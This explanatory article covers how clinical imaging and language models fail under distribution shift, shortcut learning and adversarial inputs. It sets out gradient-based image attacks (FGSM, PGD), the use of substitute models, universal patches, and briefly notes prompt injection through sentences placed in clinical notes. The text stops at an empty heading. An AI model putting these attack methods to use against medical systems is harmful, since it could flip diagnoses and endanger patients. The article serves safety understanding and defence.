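# How clinical AI fails on adversarial and out-of-distribution inputs, and how it can fail safely

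## What inputs is a clinical AI system built for, and what counts as a failure?

Clinical AI is software that takes in data about a patient, usually an image or text, and produces an output relevant to their care, such as a probability of disease, a place in a queue or a draft summary. Nearly all of it now uses machine learning. Developers collect many thousands of examples labelled with the right answer, instead of writing rules for, say, recognising a collapsed lung. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. The model tends to do well on new inputs that resemble the examples. There is little evidence about how it will behave on other inputs, but it will usually produce an answer anyway.

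In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises such software as a medical device and publishes a list, which had 1,614 entries after the update of 4 September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) reports that 1,230 of them are in radiology. The real total is probably higher. The FDA's page for the list, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, warns that it is not comprehensive, because staff find devices mainly by looking for AI-related terms in public summaries. Mesko found no authorised device that uses generative AI or a large language model, and in 2026 the FDA was still asking for public comment on how to regulate such devices, with a deadline of 19 October. Any language models that hospitals now use on clinical notes therefore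 lack this authorisation.

### One radiograph and one note

A chest X-ray can differ from what the model's developers expected as soon as it is taken. A very ill patient may be lying in bed instead of standing, the patient may be a child instead of an adult, or movement may blur the image. The file then goes to the hospital's image archive with labels for the patient, body part and view, and software uses those labels to forward chest images to the model. *A knee cannot have lung disease* (Wollek, Willem et al., 2022) identifies the labels as a weak point because staff enter them partly by hand. When a patient has had several body parts X-rayed, a mix-up can send a knee image to the model.

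CheXnet is a research classifier trained on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest radiographs. Software shrinks each image to 256 by 256 pixels and cuts out squares of 224 by 224. The network turns these into one raw number x for each of fourteen findings, such as pneumothorax (air around the lung, which can collapse it). The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) then converts each raw number to a value between 0 and 1, so that 0 becomes 0.5 and 2 becomes 0.88. If the value for a finding passes a threshold, an alert appears on the radiologist's screen. None of the fourteen outputs means "this is not a chest", so the model scores even a knee radiograph for all fourteen chest findings.

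A doctor types or dictates a clinical note, often adding to passages copied from earlier notes. When a colleague asks for a summary, software combines the developer's instructions, the note and perhaps some letters and test results into one long text called the prompt. The language model breaks the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and generates its reply one token at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. The colleague then edits or signs the draft.

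A language model that reads clinical notes can be misled by a dictation error, a local abbreviation, a copied line about a drug the patient stopped last year, or a letter about another patient. Unlike CheXNet, it receives instructions and data as the same stream of text, so a sentence inside the note can act as a command. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The model also replies in fluent prose, with no number to show how sure it is unless the developer adds one.

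### Leaving the training distribution

The training distribution is the pattern of images and diagnoses that the training examples came from, including how often each image and diagnosis occur together. Distribution shift is any difference between that distribution and the one the model is used on. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) gives a useful breakdown of these shifts using three variables: the image X, the label to predict Y, and the patient's actual anatomy Z, which nobody observes directly. The image is an imperfect measurement of Z, and a shift can be described by which link between the variables has changed.

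If the same anatomy now produces a different picture, P(X|Z) has changed, which they call acquisition shift. In their example, researchers develop a model on a high-resolution 3-tesla MRI scanner, and a hospital then runs it on conventional 1.5-tesla machines. A pathology laboratory would have the same problem if it stained its slides darker than the training laboratory did.

The patients can change too. In the MRI example, the research volunteers were mostly elderly, so younger clinic patients will have brains that differ in size and appearance. This is population shift, a change in P(Z). Prevalence shift is a change in P(Y), how common the disease is. *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* (2022) describes a case of both shifts. The training photographs of skin conditions came from clinics in the US and the test photographs from Australia and New Zealand, where the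 population and the mix of diseases differ.

Castro and colleagues regard population shift as fairly benign if the training data already cover the kinds of patient found in the new place, because a model that has captured the right relation between image and label stays valid for the new patients. That condition is hard to meet in practice. If the new disease frequency is known, prevalence shift can be corrected by weighting each training case by the ratio of its label's new frequency to the old one. The kind of shift therefore matters, and *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) points out that a correction that works for a new scanner can fail when the disease frequency has changed.

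Other inputs show diseases or objects that the training data never contained. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of a new disease that appears during a pandemic. A chest model from 2019, for instance, had no output for COVID-19. A known disease can also appear in the body in an unfamiliar way, which Castro and colleagues call manifestation shift and consider impossible to correct without strong assumptions about how the appearance has changed. The terminology is not settled, and the 2024 survey uses "covariate shift" for both new scanners and new diseases.

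An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is a single case that differs from the training data in a way that can make the output unreliable. Far-OOD inputs differ grossly from that data. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), from the device maker VUNO, describes photographs of the outside of the eye, and even chest radiographs, entering a workflow meant for retinal images and receiving a probability. Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the training data. In *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection*, Cao, Huang and colleagues (2020) created some near-OOD inputs by training a chest model on ten findings and holding back four others, including pneumothorax. A radiograph with a pneumothorax then showed the right body part from the right angle, but with a disease the model had no output for. They place incorrectly prepared images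 between these two extremes, such as a side view sent to a model for frontal views or a scan with poor contrast.

Near-OOD inputs are the harder ones to catch automatically, as the section on recognising unfamiliar images explains. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that even slight variations in how a hospital acquires its images can lower accuracy without triggering detectors that measure distance from the training data.

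Whether an input is OOD does not determine whether the model gets it wrong. A model may perform well on images from an unfamiliar scanner, and it will make mistakes on textbook cases from the hospital where it was trained.

### Changes made on purpose

Unlike the accidental problems described so far, an adversarial input is one that somebody has altered to make the model err. *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard definition for images. An image x with correct label y, changed by adding a small pattern δ, becomes adversarial if the model f gets it wrong, f(x + δ) ≠ y, and the distance between the original and altered images stays within a limit ε. In the version the survey concentrates on, ε limits the change to any single pixel, so with a small enough limit the two images look identical to a radiologist.

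The attacker finds δ by adjusting the image to increase the error of a fixed model, whereas training adjusts the model to reduce its error on a fixed image. In the common method, projected gradient descent, the attacker computes whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the error, moves each pixel a small step in that direction, trims any change that exceeds ε, and repeats.

An attacker who searches for the most damaging change can move a model's output much further than random noise of the same size. Dong and colleagues cite an early explanation by Goodfellow and others, that networks behave in a roughly linear way, so many tiny changes add up. Take an idealised model whose score is a weighted sum of 224 × 224 = 50,176 pixels, all with weights of the same size w, and suppose each pixel changes by ε. Random noise raises the score through some pixels and lowers it through others,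 so most of the effect cancels and the score typically moves by about ε × w × √50,176, or 224εw. An attacker who picks the direction for every pixel moves the score by 50,176εw, which is 224 times as far, without changing any pixel by more than the noise did. Testing a model with random noise therefore gives very little assurance that it will withstand an attack.

How worrying this is depends on the threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Someone committing insurance fraud, one of the motives Dong and colleagues mention, might want the model to classify a healthy scan as diseased, and might be able to edit the file before submitting it. In a white-box attack, that person has the model's full internals and can use the gradient calculation above. In a black-box attack, they don't have the full internals and have to work from the model's answers or a substitute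 model. An attacker targeting a language model may only need to get a sentence into the patient's record. A claim that a system is "robust" therefore means little unless it specifies the threat model.

### Scores, and how to judge them

Suppose a hospital runs a model on 1,000 chest radiographs, of which 100 show a pneumothorax. The model flags 90 of those 100, so its sensitivity is 90%. It doesn't flag 855 of the 900 without one, so its specificity is 95%. It wrongly flags the other 45, so 90 of its 135 flags, or two in three, are correct.

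In a clinic where only 10 in 1,000 patients have the condition, the same model will flag 9 true cases and about 50 false ones per 1,000 patients, even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Fewer than one in six flags will be correct because the condition is less common, even though the images are no different.

Both measures depend on where the hospital sets the threshold, but AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often just AUC) does not. It is the chance that a randomly chosen diseased case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. If two diseased patients score 0.9 and 0.4 and three healthy ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the diseased patient scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. A perfect ranking gives 1 and random guessing gives 0.5. Researchers also use AUROC to measure how well a system tells familiar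 inputs from unfamiliar ones. Wollek and colleagues got 0.5 when they relied on CheXnet alone to separate chest X-rays from other images.

AUROC measures only how well a model ranks cases. If every score in that example were halved, the AUROC would still be 0.83, but a patient who had scored 0.9 would now score 0.45. Whether the scores can be taken at face value depends on calibration. A confidence score is the probability a model assigns to its chosen output. In a two-way choice, a score of 0.97 for "malignant" means a confidence of 0.97 in "malignant", and a score of 0.03 means a confidence of 0.97 in "benign". If the model is well calibrated, about 90 of every 100 outputs with a confidence of 0.9 are right. A model that is well calibrated on the cases used to check it may be poorly calibrated on others.

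None of these figures shows that patients do better. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026) reviewed the devices on the FDA's list up to 5 December 2025 and found that only three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission.

### Silent failures, deferral and the safe state

Some failures are easy to notice because the software returns an error, the score is near 0.5, or a filter marks the image as unsuitable. The patient has no answer from the software, but somebody knows that. A silent failure is a wrong output with no such sign. *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger, 2023) defines it as an incorrect prediction with a high confidence score and shows how one can occur. The researchers trained a skin-lesion classifier on images from several sources and tested it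 on images from a cancer centre that was not among them. Some malignant lesions from that centre were smaller, brighter and rounder than the malignant ones in the training set. They looked like the training set's benign lesions, and the classifier labelled them benign with high confidence.

Bungert and colleagues stress that good calibration does not rule this out. In the example above, 10 of the 100 outputs with a confidence of 0.9 are wrong even though the calibration is perfect, and nothing distinguishes them from the 90 correct ones. The hospital also does not find out soon. Castro and colleagues point out that images in routine use arrive without a verified diagnosis, so performance after deployment is hard or even impossible to measure.

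Cao and colleagues write that a safe system "should withhold diagnosis on cases outside its validated expertise". Deferral means passing the case to a human instead of acting on the output. It helps only if the system has some signal that the case is doubtful, which is missing in a silent failure. It also takes clinicians' time, including on cases the model had right. When it defers, the system falls back to its safe state, a condition that leaves the patient no worse off than under ordinary care. For a radiograph, that might mean the usual queue and the usual radiologist, with no AI output on the screen. A later section covers how to design for this state.

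### The same error in different jobs

A wrong output, such as a score of 0.04 for a radiograph that shows a pneumothorax, can have different consequences depending on how a hospital uses the system.

When the model is a second reader, a radiologist also examines every image. If the model misses a pneumothorax, the miss does no harm as long as the radiologist spots it and trusts that judgement. But they may dismiss the finding because of the model's low score, a tendency known as automation bias. Hiding the score is a simple safe state here.

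Other systems order or filter a worklist. The FDA calls this "triage and notification" software, and AuntMinnie's *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update* counted nine such products in a single update of the FDA's list. If the software only moves suspicious scans to the front, a patient it misses waits behind everyone it flagged. If it removes apparently normal scans from the list, nobody may look at the missed patient's image. False alarms, which take only a moment of a second reader's attention, harm other patients in this setting. Wollek and colleagues describe knee images with high lung-disease scores being placed ahead of a patient with a real pneumothorax. If each scan takes five minutes to read, ten of these add fifty minutes to that patient's wait. A system that cannot judge a scan can leave it in its usual place in the queue, provided the software has not already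 reordered the scans around it.

When a model acts alone, its output is the decision. LumineticsCore works this way, screening retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease without a specialist looking at them. A chest system in the same role would send the patient with the pneumothorax home. It could still defer the case, but only if the clinic has kept a radiologist available to take it.

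## How do imaging models fail on images unlike their training images?

A model that does well at the hospital where it was trained can fail elsewhere because it learned to recognise the hospital instead of the disease, or because a new scanner shifts its scores so that the old threshold no longer fits. It can also fail when the patient has a disease that it has no output for, or when the image is unreadable or shows the wrong body part. In all of these cases, the model normally still returns a score that looks like any other.

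### Learning the hospital instead of the disease

During training, a model learns any pattern that helps it match the labels, including patterns that have nothing to do with illness. If a hospital's sickest patients all go through one scanner, that scanner's faint noise pattern predicts disease. Researchers call such a pattern a shortcut, and it stops working on images where the pattern and the disease no longer occur together.

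*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) reported an early test of whether chest X-ray networks work outside the hospitals that supplied their training images. The researchers gathered 158,323 radiographs from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained a copy of CheXnet on images from the NIH and Mount Sinai. Its AUROC for pneumonia was 0.931 on new patients from those two sources and 0.815 on patients from Indiana.

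Even the AUROC of 0.931 was misleading. Pneumonia labels appeared on 34.2% of the Mount Sinai radiographs but only 1.2% of the NIH ones, so a program that ignores the image and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient already gets an AUROC of 0.861. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen pneumonia case ranks above a randomly chosen case without pneumonia. In about 73% of such pairs from the pooled test set, the pneumonia case comes from Mount Sinai and the other from the NIH, so the program orders them correctly. In about 25%, both come from the same hospital, and the program is right half the time by chance. Adding half of the 25% to the 73% gives roughly 86%.

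Zech and colleagues trained a version of the network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. When they tested the pneumonia model on each hospital separately, where identifying the hospital doesn't help, its AUROC dropped to 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

One obvious clue to an image's source was the small metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark the patient's left or right side, because hospitals use different tokens. But cropping out the token would not have solved the problem. The researchers divided each NIH image into 49 regions and found that, on average, 36 of them were each enough to identify the NIH as the source with at least 95% certainty.

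To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, the researchers built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, that differed only in each hospital's pneumonia rate. When 5% of patients at both hospitals had pneumonia, the model scored 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. A stronger shortcut therefore made the model look better when tested at the hospitals it was trained on but perform worse at a new one. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 of its radiographs showed pneumonia, but the gap between 0.899 and 0.641 is too large to attribute to chance.

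COVID-19 detectors were a more extreme case. Several groups trained them on COVID-19 images from one source and healthy images from another, so any difference between the sources separated the sick from the healthy perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt one of these datasets from 408 COVID-19 radiographs, taken from journal figures and websites, and the 112,120 NIH radiographs. Their models reached an AUROC of about 0.99 on held-out images from the same sources, but only 0.70 to 0.76 on images from elsewhere. Guessing gives 0.5, so the models lost about half of their advantage over guessing. Performance also fell on outside images when the sick and healthy training images both came from a single region of Spain.

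DeGrave and colleagues then pasted the left-right marker from a COVID-19 radiograph into a negative one. The model's raw output rose from −13.86 to −0.01, which raised the predicted probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to just under 50%. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. They also warn that a test at a second hospital can miss a shortcut, because some shortcuts work at both. For example, COVID-19 patients were positioned differently from other patients in both of their image collections.

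How a dataset is assembled affects whether it contains shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, a follow-up on COVID-19 datasets, found that image sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in a popular collection that computer scientists had assembled, but found no such shortcuts in three collections that medical professionals had curated.

Authorised products can have the same weakness. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested a melanoma classifier approved for the European market. The researchers photographed 130 lesions, 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas, with and without the purple ink that surgeons use to mark skin. The classifier wrongly flagged 17 of the benign moles without ink and 58 with it. Cropping the marked photographs down to the lesion reduced the false alarms to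 3. The likely cause is that doctors mark suspicious lesions more often, so the training photographs of melanomas contained more ink. The classifier caught all 23 melanomas in the inked photographs, so its errors there were false alarms rather than missed cancers.

These studies are several years old, but the problem also occurs in newer kinds of imaging. In photoacoustic imaging, a laser pulse makes tissue give off ultrasound, which shows where the blood is and how much oxygen it carries. Reports in October 2026 that models for this technique had identified the machine and not the tissue came from *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* (Bender, Knopp and colleagues, 2026). The researchers studied 295 people, about half with narrowed leg arteries, whom clinicians had scanned on two machines of the same make and model. A network trained to identify the machine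 got an AUROC of 1.0, even after the researchers had corrected the images for several machine-specific flaws, including broken sensors. Networks trained to detect the disease reached only about 0.77, so the machine was much easier to identify than the disease.

Whether a disease model used that information depended on the training data. If healthy and diseased people were spread evenly over the two machines, the model worked about equally well on both. If one machine had scanned more of the diseased people, the model relied partly on which machine took the image, and when machine and disease were perfectly correlated, it relied on nothing else. Balancing the two groups across machines is easy at the start of a study and often impossible afterwards. The result is worrying because most people would have assumed that pooling images from two identical machines was safe.

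### A new scanner can shift every score

A model can rely on the right part of the image and still fail. In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) trained a network to find cancer in mammograms (breast X-rays). They set the threshold where sensitivity equalled specificity on 3,221 cases from one manufacturer's scanner, then ran the network with the same threshold on cases from three other manufacturers' scanners.

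The AUROC held up on all three, but the balance between sensitivity and specificity did not. The worst result came from a scanner in Hungary, where the network had a Youden's index of 0.295. This index is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so a useless test scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. A test that catches 98% of cancers but also flags 68% of healthy women would have roughly the same index as the network.

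The AUROC can stay high despite this because it depends only on how the model ranks patients. If the threshold is 0.5 and the new scanner adds 0.2 to every score, the ranking stays the same, but a healthy woman who would have scored 0.4 now scores 0.6, and the clinic calls her back for more tests. A hospital that checks only the AUROC before switching on a model would miss this problem.

Roschewitz and colleagues also propose a repair that needs no diagnoses. The software collects scores from the new scanner and matches them by rank to scores from the old one. If 90% of cases score below 0.7 on the new scanner and 90% scored below 0.5 on the old one, then a score of 0.7 becomes 0.5. This raised Youden's index on the Hungarian scanner from 0.295 to 0.651, and 250 cases were enough. It also cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.29 to 0.14, close to the 0.13 on the original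 scanner.

The method assumes that cancer is about equally common among the women imaged on each scanner. If a clinic really started to see more cancer, the software would treat the higher scores as a scanner effect and scale them down. It also cannot help if the model ranks patients less accurately on the new images.

A software update can cause the same problem as a new scanner. The researchers imitated an update to the image-processing software by sharpening images from the original scanner, and the balance between sensitivity and specificity changed immediately. The company that makes the AI often has no control over such updates.

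Several things tend to change at once, which makes it hard to find the cause of a failure. *The silent trial* describes how the performance of a model for detecting obstructed kidneys in children dropped steeply when its developers ran it on live cases. The children were younger than those in the training set (35 weeks on average instead of 61), more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right, and the images looked different even after the same processing. Giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney improved the AUROC only slightly. The passage of time alone may change the data enough to lower performance. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 model on a second set of patients from the same institution, collected over a period that ran almost a year longer, and the AUROC fell from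 0.76 to 0.67.

### Diseases that are not on the list

A classifier can output only the classes its developers defined. Many classifiers end in a function called softmax, which converts the raw class scores z₁, z₂, … into probabilities. The probability of class k is e^(z_k) divided by the sum of e^(z_j) over all classes j. The probabilities always add up to 1 across these classes, so none is left for "none of these".

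Suppose a chest classifier with three classes, "normal", "pneumonia" and "pneumothorax", receives a radiograph of a lung tumour and outputs raw scores of 1 for normal, 5 for pneumonia and 0.5 for pneumothorax. The exponentials of these scores are 2.7, 148.4 and 1.6, which add up to about 152.8. Dividing each exponential by that sum gives 97% for pneumonia, 1.8% for normal and 1.1% for pneumothorax.

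Subtracting 10 from each raw number gives −9, −5 and −9.5 but doesn't change the probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between the numbers. So 97% for pneumonia means only that pneumonia fits much better than the other two options. A doctor who reads "97% pneumonia" will probably take it to mean that pneumonia fits well.

CheXNet avoids the forced choice because it scores each of its fourteen findings separately and can give all of them a low score. But a patient with a disease outside the list then looks the same as a healthy one.

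Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, measured how confident networks are on images that belong to none of their classes. They used everyday images instead of medical ones, which makes the errors easy to judge. One network misread only 0.5% of handwritten digits. Given handwritten letters, it had to classify each one as a digit, and its average confidence was 82%. Some letters look like digits, as an S looks like a 5. A disease outside a medical model's classes poses a similar problem when it looks like a disease the model was trained to recognize.

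### Why confidence can stay high far from the data

Hein and colleagues found that a network's confidence need not fall as images become stranger. They trained another network on photographs of ten kinds of object, and its average confidence was 95% on new photographs of those objects, 80% on pictures of house numbers and 82.5% on blurred random noise. A confidence cut-off that accepted 95% of the new object photographs would also have accepted 82% of the noise. CheXnet has the same weakness, since Wollek and colleagues found that its scores could not separate chest X-rays from other images.

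These failures come partly from the arithmetic the networks use. Many image networks use a step called ReLU, in which each unit outputs zero if its input is negative and otherwise passes the input on unchanged. As long as no unit switches between these two states, the whole network is a linear function, and the raw score for each class is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant.

Hein and colleagues prove that, for almost any starting image, confidence in one class tends to 100% as every pixel is multiplied by a larger and larger factor α. Units switch on and off as α grows, but there are only finitely many combinations of on and off, and they prove that beyond some value of α the combination stops changing. From there on, the gaps between the raw numbers grow linearly with α. In the tumour example, pneumonia led the other two classes by 4 and 4.5. If those gaps doubled to 8 and 9, its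 probability would rise from 97% to 99.95%.

A common way to improve calibration is to divide all the raw numbers by a constant before applying softmax. This doesn't prevent the problem, because a gap that grows without limit still grows without limit after it is divided by a constant.

The theorem doesn't fully carry over to medical images, because pixels have a maximum brightness and no real radiograph can be infinitely far from the training data. But the effect also appears within the permitted range. When the researchers scaled up random noise and then cut the pixels back to legal values, all four of their ordinary networks gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of the resulting images. The theorem also covers only ReLU and closely related designs, but any network that ends in softmax must divide all its probability among the known classes.

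They also tried adding noise images to the training set and penalising the network for being confident about them. They searched around each noise image for the version that made the network most confident and trained on that. For the network trained on ten kinds of object, confidence on noise fell from 82.5% to 10%, the lowest possible with ten classes, without any loss of accuracy. Confidence on house numbers fell from 80% to 26%, but on photographs of a hundred other kinds of object it stayed at 76%. Training against noise may help with a blank or corrupted scan, but there is little reason to expect it to help with an unfamiliar disease on an otherwise normal scan. A later section covers detectors built for such cases.

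### Have larger models narrowed the gap?

Most of the networks described so far learned one task from a fairly small collection of images. Developers now often start from a foundation model, a large network that has already learned general visual features from a huge collection, often without labels. They then add a small classifier for their specific task. They hope that because the model was trained on more images, fewer new images will be unlike its training images.

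In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Foundation Models for Mammography under Domain Shift*, Nguyen, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested 15 foundation models on 15 mammography datasets from 12 countries. For each task, they trained a small classifier on one dataset and tested it on the others. AUROC fell by an average of 0.092 on the other datasets, both for breast density and for BI-RADS, the scale radiologists use to grade how suspicious a mammogram looks. AUROC for cancer did not fall on average, but the datasets defined cancer so differently that this result is hard to interpret.

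More pretraining on mammograms did not reliably help. DINOv3, a model trained on ordinary photographs, scored 0.635 for BI-RADS on the outside datasets. After Nguyen and colleagues trained it further on a large set of mammograms, its BI-RADS score fell to 0.601 and its cancer score fell from 0.677 to 0.626. The best models had learned from mammograms paired with text, but even the top one scored only 0.688 for BI-RADS, far too low to rely on. The benchmark included no older networks, so it shows that a gap remains but not whether it has shrunk.

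Laboratories stain tissue differently and scan it on different machines, and pathology foundation models pick up these differences. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten models by checking which images each one treats as similar. Only one model grouped images more by tissue and cancer than by hospital, and the difference was slight. When classifiers built on these models got a cancer type wrong, it was often because the image resembled images of other cancers from the same hospital. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a later test of 20 models by Kömen and colleagues again found none fully robust, although models with more training data tended to do better.

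Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, tested twelve pathology foundation models and some older networks on eleven realistic kinds of image change. The foundation models were consistently more robust, but the gains shrank as the models got larger, and mid-sized models did as well as larger ones or better. Accuracy still fell when the researchers made the test images less similar to the training images. *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025), a review, describes a small model, trained to imitate a bigger one, that handled changes in stain and scanner better than larger models did.

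The scanner problem seen in breast screening has appeared again. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers scanned the same slides on several devices. AUROC stayed largely stable, but calibration varied between devices. Neither model size nor the amount of pretraining reliably predicted which models would be robust. This seems to conflict with the finding that more data helps, though the two studies measured different things.

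On balance, larger-scale pretraining has narrowed the gap in pathology compared with older networks but has not closed it, and making the models even larger looks like a poor way to close the rest. A hospital that adopts a foundation model has as much reason to test it on its own images as it had with CheXNet.

### What an average hides

Suppose a model is right for 95% of patients at nine clinics and 60% at a tenth, and all ten are the same size. Its average accuracy is 91.5%, which can look acceptable even though the model is wrong for 40% of patients at the tenth clinic.

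Pooling results from different groups can produce a figure better than that of any single group. Zech and colleagues' pooled figure was 0.931, but the figures for the two hospitals were 0.805 and 0.733. In the photoacoustic study, when a model was trained on data where disease and machine were moderately correlated, its specificity differed by 50 percentage points between the two machines. The model tended to call people on one machine diseased and people on the other healthy. Results can also differ between groups of patients. *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models*, by Knopp, Bender and colleagues, examined the same disease and type of imaging for bias between men and women.

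Averages over many outside datasets have the same drawback. In the mammography benchmark, Mammo-FM beat its closest rival for BI-RADS by 0.042 on average. Nearly all of the lead came from two datasets with unusual images, one of scanned film and one of scans taken with a contrast dye. The models were about equal on the other three, so a clinic with ordinary digital mammograms would learn little from the average. For the same reason, *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) argues that developers should report how robustness varies from sample to sample, since no model it tested was robust throughout.

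Some of the patient groups that matter most aren't identified in a dataset's records. Zech and colleagues point out that many of the NIH radiographs with a pneumothorax also show a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat it. A network may learn to detect the tube, which is much easier to see than a thin rim of air. It would then do well on a test set full of treated patients but could miss people in an emergency department who still need a tube.

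## Can a deliberate change to an image reverse a diagnosis?

Yes, and it has often been easy in experiments. Researchers have reversed the output of models that analyse retinal photographs, chest radiographs, tissue slides and CT scans. In some experiments, they added a faint pattern across the whole image, which changed the model's output although the image looked the same to a doctor. In others, they used an image generator to add or remove a tumour, which misled the doctors too.

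### How a change too small to see moves the score

An attacker finds a faint pattern by adjusting the image to increase a fixed model's error. The textbook formulas call that error the loss, L, which measures how far the model's output f(x) for an image x is from the correct label y, and they write its response to each pixel as ∇ₓL. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y))

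The sign is +1 for a pixel where brightening raises the loss and −1 for a pixel where darkening does. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the limit ε is 2/255, no pixel's brightness changes by more than two of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image.

Projected gradient descent repeats the calculation with a smaller step, α:

xᵢ₊₁ = clip(xᵢ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(xᵢ), y)))

Clipping keeps every pixel within ε of its original value. Repeating the calculation helps because a network is only roughly linear, so the most damaging direction can change as the image changes.

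The idealised linear model from the first section shows how much such a small change can do. Suppose each of its 50,176 weights is +0.01 or −0.01, and it gives a radiograph a raw score of 2.94, which corresponds to a 95% probability of pneumothorax. The attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight and brightens every pixel with a negative one, each by 2/255. Every change lowers the score, and the total reduction is 50,176 × 0.01 × 2/255, or about 3.9. The score drops to about −1, and the probability to 27%.

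Random noise of the same size would typically move the score by only about 0.02, and the probability would stay at 95%.

High confidence gives little protection. When the model is confident and right, changing any single pixel barely affects the loss, but the formula uses only the sign of that effect, not its size. In this example, a model that started at 98% confidence would drop to about 50%.

Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020) made the same comparison on real networks in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*. They computed an attack pattern, then shuffled its pixels so each change kept its size but no longer lined up with what the network responds to. The limit on each change (ε) was about 2.5 of the 255 brightness steps. On tissue slides, the attack lowered AUROC from 0.87 to 0.56, while the shuffled pattern left it at 0.87. On chest radiographs,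 the attack lowered AUROC from 0.75 to 0.55, and the shuffled pattern again made no difference. The pattern was almost invisible on the slides but faintly visible on the radiographs, so changes with the same ε can be harder to hide in one kind of image than another.

### With and without access to the model

Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) gave medicine its first broad warning about these attacks in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*. They knew of no earlier thorough discussion of the possibility. A follow-up in *Science*, *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Machine Learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019), brought the warning to more readers. For the 2018 paper, the researchers built three classifiers modelled on the best published ones and attacked them with projected gradient descent, once with full access to each classifier and once with access only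 to a separately trained network of the same architecture. The table shows how often the classifiers were right.

| Task | Unaltered images | Attack with full access | Attack through a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs | 91.0% | 0% | 0.01% |
| Pneumothorax in chest radiographs | 94.9% | 0% | 15.1% |
| Melanoma in skin photographs | 87.6% | 0% | 37.9% |

When the attacker had full access to the model, the classifiers' average confidence in their wrong answers was 100%, higher than on the unaltered images. A rule that withholds low-confidence answers would have let nearly all of these errors through.

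Finlayson and colleagues also tested visible patches optimised to work on any image. These patches reduced accuracy to below 10%, even when the researchers built them using a substitute model. Ordinary patches, cut from images that the classifier strongly associated with the wrong answer, left accuracy at 67.5% or more. A patch can be in front of the camera when it takes the picture, so checking the file for later edits would not reveal it.

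An outsider is unlikely to have a hospital's model, so the results with a substitute matter more in practice, and they depend on how closely the substitute resembles the target. Many developers take the shortcut of starting from a network already trained on ImageNet, a public collection of everyday photographs. Bortsova and colleagues found that this can help an attacker, even one who can't submit test images to the target. When both the target and the substitute had started from ImageNet, the attack lowered AUROC on retinal photographs from 0.94 to 0.00. When neither had, AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.44, probably because networks with the same starting point stay similar. The effect was weaker on chest radiographs and reversed on tissue slides, where starting from ImageNet hadn't improved accuracy.

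Those figures apply when the attacker trains the substitute on the same images the developer used. Attacks made with a substitute trained on other patients from the same collection were substantially less effective, at least when the two networks shared an architecture. In earlier medical studies of such attacks, the attacker always had the developer's images, so those studies probably overstate the danger to a product trained on private data.

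Bortsova and colleagues therefore advise developers not to rely only on standard networks and public data, and not to disclose their designs. But withholding designs deprives hospitals and regulators of information they need to foresee the accidental failures described in the previous section, which affect even products that nobody is attacking.

### Do newer architectures hold up better?

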